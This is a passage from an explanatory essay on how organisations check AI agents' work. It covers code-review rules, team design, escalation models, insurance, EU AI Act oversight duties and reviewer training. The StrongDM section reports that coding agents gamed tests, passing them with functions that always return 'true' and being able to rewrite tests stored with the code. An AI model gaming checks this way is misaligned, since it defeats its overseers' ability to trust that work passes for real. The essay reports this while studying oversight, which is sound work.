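A module that developers changed five times and that eight others depend on would score 0.125 + 0.4, or about 0.53. The evidence required for a change depends on this score and on how much of the program the change could affect. At the lowest level, the change needs only passing tests for the modules it modifies. The next level requires tests for everything it could affect. Above that, the change also needs a scan for exposed passwords and similar secrets and a review that tries to find fault, and at the top level a person must approve it. *Assay* claims that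 these rules are explicit, easy to apply and stricter for riskier changes, but doesn't claim that they reduce defects.

The marketing-software company Customer.io already uses a rule like this. It reports in *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)* that an AI approves simple changes, while more complex ones need more evidence or go to a person. AI-approved changes took a median of 33 minutes, compared with 3.5 hours for all changes before the AI started approving any. High-risk changes took about a day. They may always have been slower than average, but Customer.io has no clear sign of the faster human review that Vercel found for its riskiest changes.

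For the supplier brief, the manufacturer could require a source for every figure and a stated level of confidence, which halved the share of items that needed review in Ahuja's tests. It could also require a table showing how the supplier's revenue and costs add up to its operating profit. Revenue of $400 million less ordinary costs of $370 million leaves $30 million, so the model would have to account for another $14 million to reach the reported $44 million. The table would be better than a list of one-off gains, because a model that had overlooked the warehouse sale would write that there were none, and a busy analyst might believe it.

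## Changing teams, roles and responsibility

A table that reconciles the supplier's profit would help the manufacturer's analyst, but the manufacturer would still have to decide who orders the brief, who checks it and who is responsible for mistakes. Economists have proposed several ways to reorganise firms around these decisions, mostly without testing them. Software companies have tried opposite rules for reviewing code, but few have published what happened to the quality of the code.

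### The sandwich

Catalini and colleagues expect firms to converge on an "AI Sandwich", with people on either side of a layer of machines. *Directors* turn a vague aim into instructions and limits, agents carry them out, and *liability underwriters*, who are experts in the field, look for hidden faults and take responsibility for the result. At the manufacturer, a director would ask whether the supplier could run out of cash, agents would write the brief, and an accountant would look for problems such as the warehouse sale before signing it.

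Catalini and colleagues treat a firm's capacity to check as roughly the product of its experts' experience, the hours they spend on oversight and the help they get from tools. If tools doubled the experts' speed and they spent 50% more hours on oversight, the firm could check three times as much. Catalini and colleagues advise firms to add agents only as fast as this capacity grows. The sandwich is their prediction, and they do not compare firms with and without it.

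One weakness of this design is that it separates the person who knows what the work is for from the person who checks it. In the case of the loss-making pump, every figure was correct but the question was wrong. An accountant who saw only the finished report might have signed it. The director could help with the check, but that would take up more of the time the design is meant to save.

### Smaller teams

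*The Novelty Bottleneck* predicts that the best size for a team falls as agents improve. In Liang's model, a team of n people finishes a project in a time of

cE/n + (β + γτ)n.

E is the number of decisions in the project and c is the human effort each one takes, including checking. Adding people spreads this effort more thinly, but each extra colleague also adds work for the others. They have to stay in agreement with that colleague, which costs β, and fit in what the colleague's agents produce, which costs γτ and grows with the agents' speed, τ. The fastest team has

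n = √(cE / (β + γτ))

people. For a project of 5,000 decisions, Liang's illustrative numbers are c = 1 and β + γτ = 0.5 without AI, and 0.1 and 1.5 with agents that make people ten times as productive. These numbers produce the fall from 100 people to 18 described earlier.

Most of that fall happens because there is less human work to share. If the agents required no extra coordination, the best team size would still fall to 32. The prediction also assumes projects stay the same size. A firm that used its agents to take on projects ten times as large would want a team of 58.

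Very small teams do well in the model. Five people with these agents would take 107.5 units of time, only slightly longer than the 100 units the best team needs without AI. But Liang did not measure coordination costs in real teams. A team of five also has fewer people who can review work they did not help plan.

### Passing hard cases upwards

A firm can also save its experts' time by sending them only the cases that others can't settle. The economist Luis Garicano modelled this arrangement in *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000). Workers try each problem first and pass on those they can't solve to someone who knows more. The number of cases one expert can cover is

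expert's time ÷ (time per exception × share of cases passed up).

Suppose an expert has six hours a day for exceptions and each takes 20 minutes, which allows 18 a day.

| Share settled below | Cases one expert can cover per day |
|---|---|
| 80% | 90 |
| 90% | 180 |
| 95% | 360 |
| 99% | 1,800 |

Improving the lower layer from 95% to 99% lets the same amount of expert time support five times as much work. If agents improve in this way, the same number of experts could support much more work, which seriously challenges the idea that expert attention caps what a firm can produce.

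The calculation depends on workers recognising when they are stuck. Suppose agents receive 1,000 cases a day, of which 100 are beyond them, but they recognise only 60 of the 100. The firm seems to need four experts instead of six, but 40 wrong answers go out each day without an expert seeing them. Artificial Analysis found in its office tests that current models make this kind of mistake. An escalation system therefore also needs someone to check a sample of the cases that agents mark as settled.

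Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs add AI to Garicano's framework in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025). When autonomous AI has only basic knowledge, it takes over routine cases and people move towards the exceptions, much as in the sandwich. When it knows more than most people, they can end up doing the routine work and passing the problems they can't solve to the AI. The least knowledgeable people gain most from AI that can only advise, while the most knowledgeable gain most from autonomous AI, which also raises total output more. Both models are about solving problems, and neither includes the work of finding out that a confident answer is wrong.

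### Senior sign-off at Amazon

In March 2026 Amazon's shopping site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that left customers unable to check out for about six hours. According to the Financial Times article *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, senior vice president Dave Treadwell said in a briefing note that junior and mid-level engineers needed a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a CNBC report that Treadwell also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

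Amazon denies that it introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. It says that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and none involved AI-written code. In that incident, according to Amazon, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake spread further than they should have. Roytburg reports that the Financial Times saw an earlier version of a meeting document that listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that this reference was removed before the meeting.

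The two sides therefore disagree about whether the rule exists, and neither has published figures on what it achieved. If Amazon's account of the incident is right, a senior engineer who read only the resulting change might have missed the problem, while one who knew that the wiki was out of date could have caught it. The senior engineer's knowledge of that part of the system would then limit how well sign-off works.

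Such a rule would also take up a lot of senior engineers' time. A senior engineer who spends four hours a day on reviews of 20 minutes each can sign off 12 changes. That is enough for six colleagues who each submit two changes a day, but for only three if AI doubles their output. Code authors may also become less careful once somebody else has to approve their work. One developer told Newman and colleagues that AI had already left reviewers with more responsibility and authors with none.

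### Code that nobody reviews

In July 2025 StrongDM, which sells software that controls who can use a company's systems, set up a three-person team with the opposite rule: "Code must not be reviewed by humans" (McCarthy, 2026, *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*). People may not write code either. StrongDM says people define what the system should do, the situations it must handle and the constraints that matter, and leave the rest to agents. This keeps the top layer of the sandwich and replaces much of the bottom one with automated tests.

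Ordinary tests were not enough, because the agents found that a function which always returns "true" can pass a narrow test, and they could also rewrite tests stored with the code. The team therefore wrote *scenarios*, descriptions of what a user does from start to finish, and often stored them outside the codebase. An AI model judges the results, and the team tracks *satisfaction*, the share of simulated runs that would probably satisfy the user. The agents built working copies of Slack, Google Docs and other products that StrongDM's software connects to, so that the team could run thousands of scenarios an hour without touching the real services.

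McCarthy gives no defect rates, so we cannot tell whether this works better than human review. In *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026) describes visiting the team in October 2025, when it already had working demonstrations after three months. The demonstrations are good evidence of speed but provide little evidence about rare failures. Satisfaction also gives every failure the same weight. If 99.9% of 10,000 runs succeed, the ten failures might be badly formatted messages or cases where a former employee could still log in.

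Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same kind of technology both writes the code and judges whether it works. Hiding the test scenarios from the coding agents makes it harder for them to cheat, but it doesn't catch mistakes that the coding and judging systems share.

The team's rule of thumb is to spend at least $1,000 a day on AI per engineer, which Willison puts at $20,000 a month. At $100 an hour, that would buy 200 hours of human review a month, more than one full-time reviewer per engineer. Working without human reviewers still costs money, though the comparison is not exact because the AI spending also covers writing the code.

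A team at OpenAI made human review optional. Lopopolo (2026) reports in *Harness engineering* that the team's agents wrote about a million lines of code in five months, in roughly 1,500 pull requests, for an internal product with hundreds of users. He estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long. People soon couldn't test the product fast enough to keep up, so the team gave agents access to the product's screens and logs. An agent can now reproduce a bug, fix it, and record videos of the failure and the repair.

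The engineers still had to clean up what they called "AI slop", which once took every Friday, a fifth of their week. They then wrote their standards down as rules and had agents look for violations. This produced small repairs, most of which a person could review in under a minute. Lopopolo was surprised that throughput rose as the team grew from three engineers to seven, whereas Liang's model implies that each new colleague slows the others down. Better tools over the same months could explain the rise. Lopopolo reports no defect rate and says the team does not know whether the code will stay coherent over several years.

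HumanLayer, which makes software for working with coding agents, tried leaving code unread in July 2025 but has since decided against it. In the talk *Why Software Factories Fail*, its founder (Horthy, 2026) says that when agents could not fix a problem, an engineer had to investigate code that nobody had read for months while users waited. Horthy thinks agents learn to pass tests but not to keep code easy to change, because training rewards a working fix at once, while the problems caused by bad design appear months later. He now wants people to agree the design with colleagues in advance and return to reading the code. He estimates that 30 minutes of planning can save hours of review.

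This is one company's experience, and Horthy sells a tool for the process he recommends. He admits that existing benchmarks cannot prove his claim about quality. He also cites figures from Faros AI that link heavy AI use to 58% more incidents a month and 243% more incidents per pull request. These figures are hard to reconcile, because incidents per pull request can grow faster than total incidents only if the number of pull requests falls, but Faros reports that output rose. Different ways of averaging across teams might explain the discrepancy.

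### Paying people to find errors

*The Verification Shift* (2026), from the Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation, argues that reviewers who are paid mainly for speed will approve whatever they receive, so firms should hold them accountable for the errors they miss. Paying a bonus for each error caught can make matters worse, although it seems simpler. For example, a reviewer might have a long backlog of briefs, 5% of which contain an error, and can either read carefully or skim.

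| | Reading carefully | Skimming |
|---|---|---|
| Time per brief | 10 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Share of errors caught | 80% | 20% |
| Errors caught per hour | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Errors missed per hour | 0.06 | 1.20 |

A reviewer who skims gets through five times as many briefs and catches more errors per hour, so the bonus for catching errors rewards skimming. Penalties for missed errors work better. If the firm also pays $10 a brief, the reviewer earns $240 an hour more by skimming, and a penalty of more than about $210 per missed error would cancel that advantage. But if only one missed error in ten is discovered, the penalty has to be more than about $2,100, which few employees would accept. A firm could instead pay a salary and judge reviewers by the share of planted errors they catch, which it can measure immediately.

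There is little evidence that any of these schemes works. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. Of the developers Newman and colleagues surveyed, 27% had seen their managers or organisation encourage review and 24% had seen them measure and prioritise code quality. One interviewee mentioned a target of merging three pull requests a week, which rewards output whether or not anyone has checked it.

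### Insurance and warranties

A firm that can't check everything could pay someone else to bear the losses from errors. Catalini and colleagues expect AI companies to sell guaranteed results and charge a higher premium for tasks that are harder to check. Suppose one supplier brief in 100 is wrong and each wrong brief costs the manufacturer $500,000. An insurer would have to charge at least $5,000 a brief to cover its losses. If an accountant's three-hour check, at $60 an hour, cut the error rate to one in 500, the insurer could charge $1,000. The manufacturer would spend $180 to save $4,000 on the premium, so insurance would give it a reason to check.

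The insurer would need to know both error rates, so it would face the same measurement problem as the manufacturer. Also, if many customers use the same model, a single flaw could lead to hundreds of claims at once, which is harder to insure against than unrelated accidents.

Catalini and colleagues give one example of such insurance. In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, launched an insured agent after a certification process that included simulated attacks. They report no record of claims. Stanford Law School finds that vendors of software that no person has reviewed still use "as is" terms, which disclaim responsibility for faults. Insurers have no category for such software, and investors would see a generous warranty as a liability the company did not have to accept.

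### The legal duty to oversee

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

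These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and personal credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most of the office work discussed so far falls outside both groups. The manufacturer's supplier brief would not count as high-risk, but a system that ranked its job applicants generally would.

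Critics doubt that naming an overseer protects anyone. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that people with little control over an automated system can end up absorbing the blame when it fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight required. In his view, the policies therefore make faulty systems look acceptable. He would require agencies to show that their oversight works before relying on it.

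A recruiter who has to approve 200 AI-ranked applications an hour has 18 seconds for each. The recruiter may have full authority to override the ranking but no realistic chance of noticing that it is wrong. The Act requires *effective* oversight, which gives regulators some basis for objecting, but it sets no minimum time per case and no share of errors that an overseer must catch. Personal responsibility could still help if it led the recruiter to insist on more time and the employer didn't punish people for slowing the work down.

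### Keeping a supply of people who can check

All of these designs need experts, and firms that give routine work to AI may train fewer of them. Catalini and colleagues propose rotating juniors through supervised checking, with unusual cases and records of past failures as teaching material. The Deloitte-HKU Lab for Organizational Transformation warns that checking is not a junior task. A firm could act on both views by having a junior and a senior check the same brief separately and then compare their findings, but this takes more of the senior's time than checking the brief alone.

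Code review alone no longer seems to provide this training. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 62% said their review exchanges with code authors felt less like mentoring than before AI-assisted coding, and 19% disagreed. One reviewer complained of being "just a pass through back to these LLMs", because authors handed the review comments to their AI agents.

Training posts are expensive to maintain. Suppose a firm needs 20 reviewers and loses two a year, training takes four years, and half the trainees leave before finishing. The firm must take on four trainees a year and will have about 12 at any time. If each trainee costs $50,000 a year more than their work is worth, the firm spends $300,000 for every reviewer it gains. A competitor can hire that reviewer without having paid for the training, so each firm has a reason to leave the training to others.

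People who already have the skill may need to practise without AI. Airlines have faced a similar problem for decades, and in 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. The pilots' instrument scanning and control of the aircraft had held up fairly well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner and colleagues suggest that these mental skills last longer in pilots who stay actively engaged while supervising the automation. The study did not test whether extra practice restores the skills, and reviewing accounts is a different skill from flying.

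The manufacturer could try this with only 20 extra hours of work a year if its analysts wrote four of their forty annual supplier briefs by hand, at eight hours each instead of three. They could also have an agent write the same four briefs and compare the results. Four comparisons a year are far too few to establish an error rate, but they might show the analysts what kinds of mistakes to look for, in their own work as well as the agent's.
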